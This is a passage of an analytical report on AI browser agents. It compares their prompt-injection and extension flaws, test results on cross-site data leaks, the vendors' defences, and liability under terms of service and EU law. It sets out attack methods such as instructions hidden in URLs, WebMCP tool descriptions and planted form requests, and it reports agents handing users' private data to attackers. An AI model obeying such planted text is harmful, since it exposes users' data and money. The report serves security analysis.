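Chrome lets extensions alter ordinary websites, including the Gemini site when a user opens it in a tab. But when the same site loads in the side panel, Chrome gives it much greater powers so that Gemini can carry out complex tasks. The flaw let an extension alter the site in the side panel too. An attacker could have switched on the camera and microphone without consent, read files on the computer, taken screenshots of other sites or shown a phishing page inside a trusted part of the browser. The user only had to install the extension and click the Gemini button.

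Unit 42 says it reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* (2026) gives the date as 23 November. Google released the fix on 6 January 2026, so it took about 11 weeks by the first date and six by the second. Anthropic fixed its side of ShadowPrompt, the flaw that let any web page give Claude instructions, in under three weeks. Two cases of different complexity can't establish which company is quicker, but Google owned every component here and still needed at least six weeks. (Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser to businesses and promotes it in the same report.)

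The case also shows a risk of building the agent into the browser. Google can give its own panel more permissions than Chrome gives a rival's extension, and anyone who hijacks the panel gets those permissions too.

More flaws followed in Glic, the name that Chrome's code uses for the Gemini feature. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11187* describes one that let a web page bypass navigation restrictions in versions before Chrome 149. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13896* (2026) describes another with the same effect, which Google fixed in Chrome 150. Chrome's security team rated both as medium severity. Neither entry identifies the restrictions, so they may not be the agent's site limits. Still, a second similar flaw so soon after the first suggests that such rules are hard to implement completely.

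A third Glic flaw, a memory error in Chrome versions before 149, could have helped an attacker escape the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Averlon's *CVE-2026-10990* lists it as critical, with a score of 9.6 out of 10. Chrome's team rated it medium, probably because the attacker would already have needed control of the process that displays web pages. In July Google also listed a high-severity flaw in a component called Actor, which its own staff had found in May (Google's release notes, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*). Judging by its name, Actor seems to be the code that carries out the agent's actions, though the entry doesn't explain it.

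The number of entries is a poor measure of whether Gemini in Chrome is getting less safe. Bawa attributes a general rise in reported Chrome bugs to AI models getting better at finding them. Google is also using Gemini to find bugs, and once its staff fix one, attackers can no longer use it against an updated browser.

### A report that moved between teams

Google responded differently to one attack on the assistant. Cato Networks, a security company, had found that instructions hidden in a web address could influence several browser assistants, and named the technique HashJack. It reported the problem to Chrome's bug bounty on 23 August 2025. A Chrome engineer reproduced it within two days, but Google rated the behaviour low severity and didn't treat HashJack itself as a vulnerability. Google then directed Cato to a separate programme for Gemini-related reports. Cato filed there on 1 October,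 and two days later Google closed the report, classing the behaviour as intended and declining to fix it.

Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* reports that the technique mostly worked on Gemini in Chrome but failed on Claude for Chrome and Atlas. Chrome often rewrote the resulting links, which made the attack less harmful. Google knew of the risk and reached a decision about it, but the vulnerability report still had to pass between a browser programme and an AI programme, even though Google ran both.

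Parker later announced that Google would pay researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries in Chrome. Google's separate bounty for AI products excludes prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The difference fits Google's design, because the company expects planted text to fool the model sometimes and relies on the browser to contain the result.

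### What Google discloses about attack rates

Google measures how often attacks on the Chrome agent succeed. Its automated testing systems build hostile websites, using attacks that security researchers wrote and variations that language models generate from them. The tests prioritise attacks delivered through adverts or strangers' social media posts, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as stealing credentials or money. Parker says engineers can tell from the results whether a change has made the agent safer or less safe.

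But Parker gives no rate, nor do Bawa's April update and Berschadski's August account. PPC Land noted that the auto browse announcement also contained no benchmark results or adversarial test findings. These posts describe how Google's defences fit together, but readers can't tell from them how many attacks reach the critic, how many it stops, or how often it blocks something the user wanted.

A rate for Gemini alone wouldn't fill that gap. Perplexity's *BrowseSafe++*, for instance, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without Chrome's critic or site limits. The model did poorly, which illustrates why Google would want protections outside the model.

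### WebMCP and tools from strangers

Google is also letting websites offer tools that an agent can call directly, through WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol). A restaurant could offer a booking tool that takes a date and a party size, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right boxes and click through a calendar. As of September 2026, Chrome was running WebMCP as an origin trial, a public test that websites sign up for.

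In June Google's *Agent security considerations for WebMCP* (2026) warned that attackers could use these tools to hijack agents in two ways. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description. An honest site can offer a tool that returns text written by strangers, such as customer comments, and that text may contain an attack. Google advises developers to build several of the protections that Chrome's own agent uses, including site limits, user confirmation and a critic. It also warns against relying on training alone, saying it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself".

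Google's *WebMCP tool security* (2026), a companion guide for websites, recommends that sites label their tools. One label marks tools that return untrusted content, another marks tools that do something consequential, such as transferring money, and a third marks tools that only read information. Google advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. The labels help when a site is honest and careful, but a hostile site can label a harmful tool read-only, and an agent that relied on that label might skip the confirmation the user needed.

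Google also gave agent developers a guide, with sample instructions that treat everything WebMCP returns as untrusted. Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack* is therefore only partly right to argue that the guidance makes closing this attack surface the website's job, not the agent's. If both sides follow the advice, their protections overlap. The danger is that a forum's operator leaves comments unlabeled, expecting agents to distrust them anyway, while an agent's developer distrusts only labeled content.

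Sites may not control all the tools on their own pages. Chang, Yu and Yeh (2026) identify an attack in which a third-party script adds tools during a session. Many sites load third-party scripts for advertising or analytics, and browsers generally treat a script as part of the page that loads it. A limit based on the site's origin could therefore allow the added tools as if they were the site's own.

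### Rules for rival agents

The WebMCP guide for agent developers ends with a notice that Google may change the Chrome Web Store's policies as it learns more about agents in extensions. If it did, Google would be writing rules specifically for products that compete with its own.

Security is a good reason for the browser's owner to have that power. The ClaudeBleed flaw and its successors required a malicious extension on the user's computer. Anthropic can make Claude's extension distrust other extensions, but only Google can remove a malicious one from the store. Walton (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* a ban, enforced from 1 August, on extensions designed to get around the safeguards of AI services. That rule should protect Claude's users as well as Gemini's. The same update limits an extension to collecting data strictly necessary for its one disclosed purpose, which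 reduces the data a compromised extension can have gathered. Google could go further and offer its site limits to every agent that runs in Chrome, so that Anthropic and OpenAI would no longer have to approximate them in their own software.

Google has a conflict of interest because it sets the rules for Chrome extensions and also competes with some of them. A general-purpose agent such as Claude's extension may need to read almost any page, and Google judges how much of that data is strictly necessary. Gemini comes with the browser and needs no place in the store. A stricter rule on what extensions may read or click could protect users from attacks and also make Claude less useful than Gemini, and an outsider would struggle to tell which effect Google wanted. Rivals must also send urgent security fixes through Google's store, so Google can affect how soon users get them. A developer gets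 one appeal for each policy violation Google finds, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates*.

None of the changes Walton announced singles out rival agents, and the ban on defeating AI safeguards benefits those agents. Google's incentives are also mixed. Parker's design hides adverts from the agent when they come from sites unrelated to the task, although Google earns much of its revenue from advertising. Still, Google can weigh security against usefulness for its own agent and adjust Chrome to suit, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to build their Chrome agents around Google's decisions.

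## Tests across several products: does owning both parts make an agent safer?

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, ran the same tests on seven AI assistants that run in web browsers. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, they assumed that prompt injection would sometimes work and examined what an attacker could then reach through each product. Their study is a better basis for comparison than the companies' own results, because each company tests its own agent with attacks it chose itself.

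### What the same-origin policy stops

The same-origin policy dates from 1995. In the University of Washington's account of the study, Roesner recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack.

A page's origin consists of three parts of its address: the protocol, the host name and the port number, which identifies a service on the host. Two pages share an origin only if all three parts match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page have different origins. When a script on one page tries to read data belonging to another, the browser compares the two origins and blocks access if they differ. Many pages also contain frames, which display content from another site, such as an advert or a payment form. The policy stops the page and the frame from reading each other's content.

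The policy doesn't restrict people. A user can copy an account number from the bank's site and paste it into a form elsewhere, and the browser treats this as intentional. An agent can move data the same way, by reading the bank's page and typing what it read into another one. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed from one origin to the other.

### Seven products, four of them exposed

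Roesner and Kohlbrenner built small websites on which a fictional Alice lists the animals she likes. The main page listed cats, and a frame from a different site listed horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An agent that answered "horses" had read content from the other site. Other pages tested whether the agent could see passwords, read other tabs or type into a form. When an agent didn't do what they asked, they repeated the request at least three times in new chats.

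| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes, with auto browse |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Only after the user allows a switch to Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo | No | No |
| Copilot in Microsoft Edge | No | No |
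| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

The first four have both abilities an attacker needs, but only Atlas carried data between sites in an attack. The researchers showed that a page could take content from a frame inside it, and that a frame could take content from the page around it. The second is more worrying in practice because the frame could be an advert on a webmail page.

The researchers' simple injection failed against Claude, Gemini and Comet because the models refused to follow instructions in web content, and the researchers didn't try to develop a better one. They also chose permissive settings for two products, using Atlas while logged in and turning on Claude's "Act without asking". So the study demonstrated one attack and found three products in which a better injection could have done the same.

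Gemini was still reading frames from other sites weeks after Google published its design for hiding unrelated frames. That fits Google's statement that the first version did not separately limit what the agent could read.

Only Claude showed that it could run its own code inside a web page. Anthropic's extension has permission to access every site, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be especially careful with it. Claude and Atlas could also read passwords that appeared on the screen only as dots.

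A web page can also mislead an agent without injecting instructions. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew on earlier chats that mixed information from different sites. If a user visits a phishing page that gives a false telephone number for their bank, the agent may identify the page as fake at the time but could still give the user that number weeks later, with no record of its source. A detector that looks for planted instructions would miss this because the page contained only a false fact.

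### What separated the four from the rest

The exposed products gave their agents much the same access as a person at the keyboard, while Firefox gave its assistant very little. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox writes a prompt that contains the main page's text and leaves out any sign that the page has frames. Ordinary code imposes this limit, and the user can read the prompt in the chat. The assistant can't book a flight or fill in a form, which is a large part of why it is safer.

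Two comparisons within the study help separate this access from ownership of the model. Firefox lets users choose a chatbot from another company, and the researchers found no difference between Claude and ChatGPT there. An Anthropic model could therefore power an exposed product in Chrome and an unexposed one in Firefox.

Atlas provides the opposite comparison. OpenAI made the model, the agent software and the browser, but Atlas was exposed with Agent Mode on and not with it off. (Even with it off, Atlas had sometimes read frames in early trials, so that limit may have come from the model's training rather than from code.)

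How restrictive Copilot in Edge seems also depends on which boundary someone tests. It ignored frames completely, but it was the only agent that read several tabs from different sites without asking. Its replies to the researchers indicated that it couldn't interact with pages, so a hostile page had no obvious way to make it type what it had read elsewhere.

### How the companies answered

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity hadn't answered when the paper went to press, but the University of Washington later listed Perplexity as having declined the report too. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

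The researchers reported that if the model is fooled, nothing else in Atlas prevents the theft. That is a weakness in the product even if nobody has yet written text that fools the model. By asking for a complete attack, OpenAI, which owns both the model and the browser, made action on the product's flaw depend on someone first showing that the model fails. A deployer with a licensed model might have taken such a report more seriously, because it couldn't count on being able to fix the model.

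Trail of Bits, the firm that had audited Comet, tested several products for missing isolation between sites. The vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) doesn't name the products. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, but readers can't tell which agents most need the change.

### How often data crosses between sites

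Wang and colleagues, a separate group from Duke, Stanford and Berkeley, measured how often agents carry private data to the wrong site. They built imitations of ten kinds of private site, including banks, email and pharmacies, and of five sites where a leak would do harm, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first did an ordinary task that involved the user's private data, then a second task on another site, where the researchers had planted a request for that data. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly what the attacker wanted.

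Testers ran each of the 50 combinations by hand three times on both Atlas and Comet. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 61% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and somewhere between those two rates with GPT-5.4.

This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of common ownership. OpenAI could train its model for Atlas, while Perplexity had to use three other companies' models unmodified, and the results were almost the same. With 150 runs for each, however, the test could miss a true difference of ten percentage points. Atlas, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, was also the only agent tested whose seller owned the model, and the commercial products were tested only with hand-written attacks.

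The destination site mattered more than whether one company owned both parts of the agent. On Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole form, both products leaked the data in at least 28 of 30 runs, regardless of the model. A request for personal details looks normal on a form, which probably made the attack harder to recognise.

The group also ran the same models in three open-source agents, and the software around the model made a large difference. With GPT-5.4, bank data ended up on Reddit in 86% of runs with SeeAct, 59% with VisualWebArena and 27% with BrowserOS. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer agents such as BrowserOS do better partly because their standing instructions warn the model about prompt injection. The model also mattered, since replacing GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini raised BrowserOS's rate from 27% to 60%.

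BrowserOS could break the policy even without an attacker. When a user asked it to summarise a page and enter the summary in a text box, in every run it included private text from a frame belonging to another site.

The group's remedy, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the agent rewords the data. Before the agent writes the data to a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user, so it depends on users reading what they approve. It eliminated the leaks in the group's own tests and slowed the agent by roughly 2% to 6%. SOPGuard is part of the agent software, so Perplexity could build something like it for Comet without help from any model provider.

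### Two demonstrations by security companies

In June 2026 LayerX reported that a hostile web page got six agents to hand over login credentials from a code repository. The credentials were harmless and came from a test file. All six agents failed, so the test can't show which product is safest, but the companies' responses differed.

| Product | Reported to the company | Outcome, according to LayerX |
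|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Perplexity closed the report without acting |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | OpenAI fixed it |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic's patch failed |

Owning both the model and the product may have helped OpenAI fix the problem, but Anthropic also owns both. Perplexity could at least have required confirmation before Comet read from a logged-in account. LayerX recommends this, and it needs no change to the model.

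Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented a second set of attacks at the Black Hat conference that August. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, the targets were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge. The attacks required no click from the user, and their effects ranged from stolen data to control of the user's computer. Zenity reports that some companies patched quickly, while others regarded the behaviour as intended.

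In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) traces the exposures to design decisions that differ between products. Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, Comet gives access to the user's files, Gemini and Edge can reach services running on the user's own machine, and Claude can run scripts on any website. Bargury calls these "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and describes safety training as the main protection against their misuse. The first point agrees with the Washington results, but the claim about safety training is too broad for Google, whose published design also has a separate critic and limits on where the agent can act.

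### A malicious extension reaches five products

Forever Security, another security company, tested what a malicious browser extension could do to five products and called the finding BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the results, published in September. The user had to have already installed the extension, and nobody had seen the attack used outside a demonstration.

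| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read files and browsing history, take screenshots | $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 |

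The Chrome entry is the Gemini panel flaw, which Google fixed before it launched auto browse. That timing probably explains why the extension couldn't control an agent in Chrome. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July and rated its severity 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the Chrome flaw. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no public vulnerability numbers and rest on Forever Security's account.

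The researchers considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had given its agent broad powers. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, as with the earlier flaws in Claude's extension, because the attacker's extension could send commands that appeared to come from the vendor.

Edge appears on this list although Copilot couldn't type into a page in the Washington tests. Microsoft may have given Copilot new abilities between the two tests, or the two teams may have tested different modes. In either case, Edge's good result in February is weak evidence of how it would have done in September.

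### Comparing the models alone

A model's resistance to attack is one obvious alternative to ownership as an explanation for an agent's safety, and it is easier to measure in isolation. Even so, *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* (2026) reports VentureBeat's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each measured prompt injection differently.

Gray Swan's attacks come closer to a common test. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 compares models from several companies on 1,130 of them. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the best model from another company. The models were not all tested under the same conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The card also predates GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's figure of 8.5% for Astra also allows 15 attempts, but it comes from a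 different collection of Gray Swan attacks, so comparing it with Anthropic's 2.0% does not show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable.

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested two companies' models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in identical software. Both faced the same hand-written attacks during tasks on imitation websites, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. That count excludes a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. Given the sample size, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 2.6%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions were to follow any notices on the page, so Saban concluded that the resistance comes from the model's training.

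But these two models leaked data in more than 60% of runs in Comet, where the attacks were also hand-written. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Saban thinks the failed attacks used phrases that models have learned to reject, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote theirs to look like natural content for each page. The agents in Wang's study had also just handled the private data, and their second task often involved posting something anyway. Comet's own software may also have contributed.

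Saban's other result is further evidence that a model's resistance to attacks can vary. When the attacks were in files that a programming agent loads, they succeeded on average 33.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4.

Whatever the right ranking is, a company like Perplexity can license a strong model for the agent it sells instead of owning one.

### Does integration predict the result?

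The next table sorts the main products by how much of the agent one company owns. It leaves out Opera Neon, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

| Product | Company's own model? | Company's own browser? | Could carry data between sites, early 2026 | Leaks in Wang and colleagues' test | LayerX's test | BragJack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Affected |
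| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Agent Mode | 66% | Leaked, then fixed | Not tested |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested | Leaked, patch failed | Affected |
| Perplexity Comet | Largely not | Yes | Yes | 61% to 67% | Leaked, report closed | Affected |
| Copilot in Edge | Largely not | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested | Affected |
| Brave Leo | Largely not | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
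| Firefox AI Mode | No | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

If anything, integrated agents did worse in the Washington column, where all three were exposed, compared with one of the other four. But if ownership made no difference, all three would still be among the four exposed products about 11% of the time by chance. Seven products are too few to settle the question, and the other tests add little because almost every product in them failed.

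Permissions fully explain the same column, since every product that could type into a page was exposed and no other product was. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers called a product exposed if its agent could both read across sites and act. But it does explain why the integrated agents did badly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, like Perplexity, were selling agents that act for the user, while Firefox, Brave and Edge offered assistants that mostly read. A fair test of ownership would compare agents with the same powers, and of those four companies' agents, only Perplexity's Comet relies largely on outside models.

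The three open-source agents used the same model, but their product designs led to large differences in results. Integrated products also differ from one another; Gemini, for example, did worse against HashJack.

The testers' interests may have affected which results they published. LayerX sells a browser security platform and is becoming part of Akamai, a larger security company. Zenity and Forever Security have similar reasons to publicise attacks that work. Security companies rarely announce that a product withstood their tests, so we can't tell from the failures across six products how many other attacks those products stopped. The Washington researchers had nothing to sell, but gifts from Microsoft helped fund their work, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products. They disclosed the gifts and reported that Copilot could freely access other tabs.

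None of these studies measured how quickly and thoroughly a company repairs its agent, which is what common ownership ought to improve most. To measure that, researchers would need to report the same attack to every company on the same day, then repeat it after each fix, along with new variants. LayerX's results come closest, but LayerX reported to Anthropic almost three months after it reported to OpenAI, and its table gives no date for OpenAI's fix.

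## Who bears the loss under the terms of service and the law

Fixing a flaw quickly protects the next user, but it doesn't recover a deleted file or a payment. The companies' terms of service leave most of that loss with the user. EU law overrides many of those terms for consumers. American users must rely on a mix of state and federal rules, most of which predate browser agents.

### What users agree to

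Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including messages, purchases and changes to data. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the contract for individual customers, makes the user responsible for all "Actions".

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, similarly make users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf, including transactions, and for oversight that suits the task. OpenAI doesn't name its browser agent there, but the phrase is broad enough to include it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes users responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". On the same page, Google warns that Gemini might buy something without the user's permission.

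After an attack, a user could dispute what some of these clauses cover. Anthropic defines Actions as steps that its services take on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs. If a stranger's email makes Claude empty a mailbox, the user can argue that Claude acted on the stranger's input, so the deletion falls outside the definition. OpenAI's clause is also limited to actions on the user's behalf. Google's clause has no such limit, and Google lists prompt injection among the risks.

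Even a user who won that argument might recover very little, because each company caps what it will pay. The table shows the caps for US consumers. OpenAI's cap comes from its *Terms of Use* (2026), and Google's is given as reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

| Company | Cap (whichever is greater) | Cap for a customer who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100 | $120 |
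| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100 | $240 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200 | $240 |

All three companies acknowledge that the law may not allow these limits in full, and Google's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Anthropic also requires consumers to indemnify it, which means covering its costs if someone else makes a claim over the consumer's use of Claude. OpenAI requires this only of businesses. If a planted instruction made Claude send a user's address book to a stranger, Anthropic's terms couldn't stop the people listed in it from suing Anthropic, because they never agreed to those terms. But Anthropic could try to recover its costs from the user.

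Anthropic also doesn't accept responsibility for losses from third-party content, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for third-party output that reaches users through features such as browsing. Prompt injection arrives in this kind of material, so either company could argue that a loss came from someone else's web page and not from its agent.

OpenAI's US terms send most disputes to individual arbitration and rule out class actions, although users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Users can also go to small claims court, which is probably more practical for a loss of a few hundred dollars.

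Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, points out that a company that builds its agent on another company's model can accept limited duties to customers even when the model provider accepts none. Perplexity could, for example, promise to refund purchases that its Comet browser made because of an instruction planted in a web page. OpenAI and Anthropic make no such promise in their consumer terms, although they are better placed to do so because they can retrain their models after each attack and so reduce their future costs.

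### Whether a user can carry out these duties

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, and none explained how a user could do this. The user can change the request, but the company chooses the model, its standing instructions and the filters around it. The paper calls the resulting responsibilities "unworkable".

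Their study covered AI services in general. The problem is worse for a browser agent because it can send an email before the user sees it, whereas a user can read a bad answer and ignore it. Anthropic tells users in its terms not to rely on Actions without independently confirming their accuracy. A user who approves each step can do that to some extent, but step-by-step approval is no longer the default in Claude's side panel.

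Google asks users to review a plan before a task starts. Users can catch a misunderstood request this way, but the agent may not encounter the hostile text until after they approve the plan. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says its safeguards aren't intended to replace monitoring by users. Yet customers on its most expensive subscription can request up to 200 tasks a day. If each took five minutes, watching them one after another would take almost 17 hours.

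Anthropic advises users to stop the task if Claude changes the subject or opens an unexpected site. That helps when an attack visibly disrupts the task, but in Perplexity's tests, the agent usually finished the user's task as well as the attacker's.

Some of the duties are reasonable, because a user can choose which accounts to connect, keep the agent away from online banking and read a confirmation request before paying. Someone who ignores a clear warning that the agent is about to send €2,000 to a stranger has made a mistake that the company could not easily prevent. But users can't see hidden text or know which wording gets past a classifier, so making them responsible for those failures does nothing to prevent the failures.

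Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied may be unfair under EU consumer law. Only a court can decide whether a particular clause is unfair.

The companies already offer Europeans better terms. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care, sets no monetary cap on its liability and lets them sue in their local courts. It accepts responsibility for losses that it caused by breaching the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. OpenAI has publicly said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so it would struggle to argue that a successful attack was unforeseeable. The cap of $100 or 12 months' fees still applies to business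 use.

Google's terms for Germany make it liable for financial loss or property damage caused by slight negligence only if it breached an essential contractual duty, and then only for typical, foreseeable damage. The terms also prohibit prompt injection, but that is little help against an attacker who never agreed to them.

### One attack under the AI Act

Suppose that in early 2027 a consumer in Germany asks a browser agent to sort a private inbox. The company launched the agent that January. A planted email makes the agent delete family photos from the consumer's cloud storage, forward private messages to a stranger and send €2,000 to the attacker.

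The AI Act mostly determines which regulator can question the company. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as a company that builds an AI model into a system, whether the model is its own ("vertically integrated") or supplied by another company under contract. OpenAI and Perplexity therefore both count as downstream providers. A company that owns both the model and the system still has the duties attached to each.

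Ownership matters much more under Article 75, which the EU amended in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. That power has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

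The AI Office should therefore supervise Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT's agent. When Comet runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model, a national authority would normally supervise Comet, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the planted email worked because of weaknesses in both, each regulator might examine only its own half of the failure. The gap in responsibility between supplier and deployer could then reappear between the regulators. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive role, including certain high-risk systems and systems used in law enforcement. These exceptions probably don't cover an ordinary agent sorting private email.

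A single regulator still needs the means to investigate. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission, whose evaluation unit had 36 people, was gaining the power to demand access to leading models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 15, the Act's most relevant security rule, requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err, which describes prompt injection well. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent for general errands like this one isn't normally high-risk. The agent could become high-risk if, for example, an employer used it to rank job applicants. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

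Some duties do apply to an agent that isn't high-risk:

- Article 5 bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation.
- Article 50 requires the provider to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Article 53 requires the model provider to document the model and, if other companies build on it, to explain its capabilities and limits to them.
- Article 55 adds adversarial testing, the reduction of systemic risks and the reporting of serious incidents for the most capable models.

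The last two apply to the model, including when its provider uses it in its own product. They don't limit how often attacks in a browser may succeed. The Act also doesn't give the consumer a right to compensation for the photos, messages or money. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether a successful injection is a vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It classes browsers, including Chrome and Comet, as "important" products, which will face stricter checks than ordinary software when most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. An extension such as Claude in Chrome may fall under the ordinary rules because its main function is not to display web pages. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to function, if the manufacturer designed it or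 is responsible for it. This should include an agent's cloud model when the same company makes both, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that Perplexity licenses from another company.

One part has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. These duties extend to products already on the market.

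The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. If an email can get an agent to send €2,000 to a stranger, the agent has a vulnerability under this definition, which doesn't require a programming error. But the companies haven't always classified such behaviour as a vulnerability. Google closed a report about HashJack as intended behaviour, and OpenAI declined the Washington researchers' report because it lacked a complete attack.

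Treating prompt injection in general as a vulnerability also raises a practical problem. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. If models' general tendency to follow planted text counted as a vulnerability, no browser agent could easily comply. A regulator is more likely to treat a specific, repeatable technique as the vulnerability, such as a way of disguising text that gets past one version of an agent's safeguards.

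The company would then have to report the planted email if it had reliable evidence that an attacker had used the technique against a real user. Demonstrations by Brave or LayerX don't trigger the duty, because good-faith researchers are not malicious actors. The thousands of hostile pages in Perplexity's *BrowseSafe++* study are evidence of attempted attacks, but they don't prove that any agent obeyed the planted instructions. The company may never learn of a successful attack, because the payment looks as if the user made it.

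The company might have to report the attack even if a regulator decided that it did not exploit a "vulnerability", because the Act separately requires reports of severe incidents, including those that impair a product's ability to protect sensitive data.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maker. Koi reported ShadowPrompt to Anthropic 39 days before it told Arkose, whose code contained half of the flaw. Such a duty is meant to prevent delays like this, but lawyers could dispute whether a CAPTCHA hosted on a company's website is a component of its browser extension.

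### Which losses a defective agent has to pay for

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives consumers the clearest route to compensation. Each member state has to adopt it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a type of damage the directive covers, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim.

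Agents that launched earlier may remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't expressly mention software or lost data. The new directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction) treat a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market from the date of the change. Companies replace the models in their agents every few months, but a court would have to decide whether this counts as a substantial modification.

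The new directive treats the three losses very differently.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? | Another possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted family photos | Yes, if the data was not used for professional purposes and its loss cost the user something | The seller's legal guarantee, or a claim for breach of contract |
| Leaked private messages | Not on its own | Data protection law |
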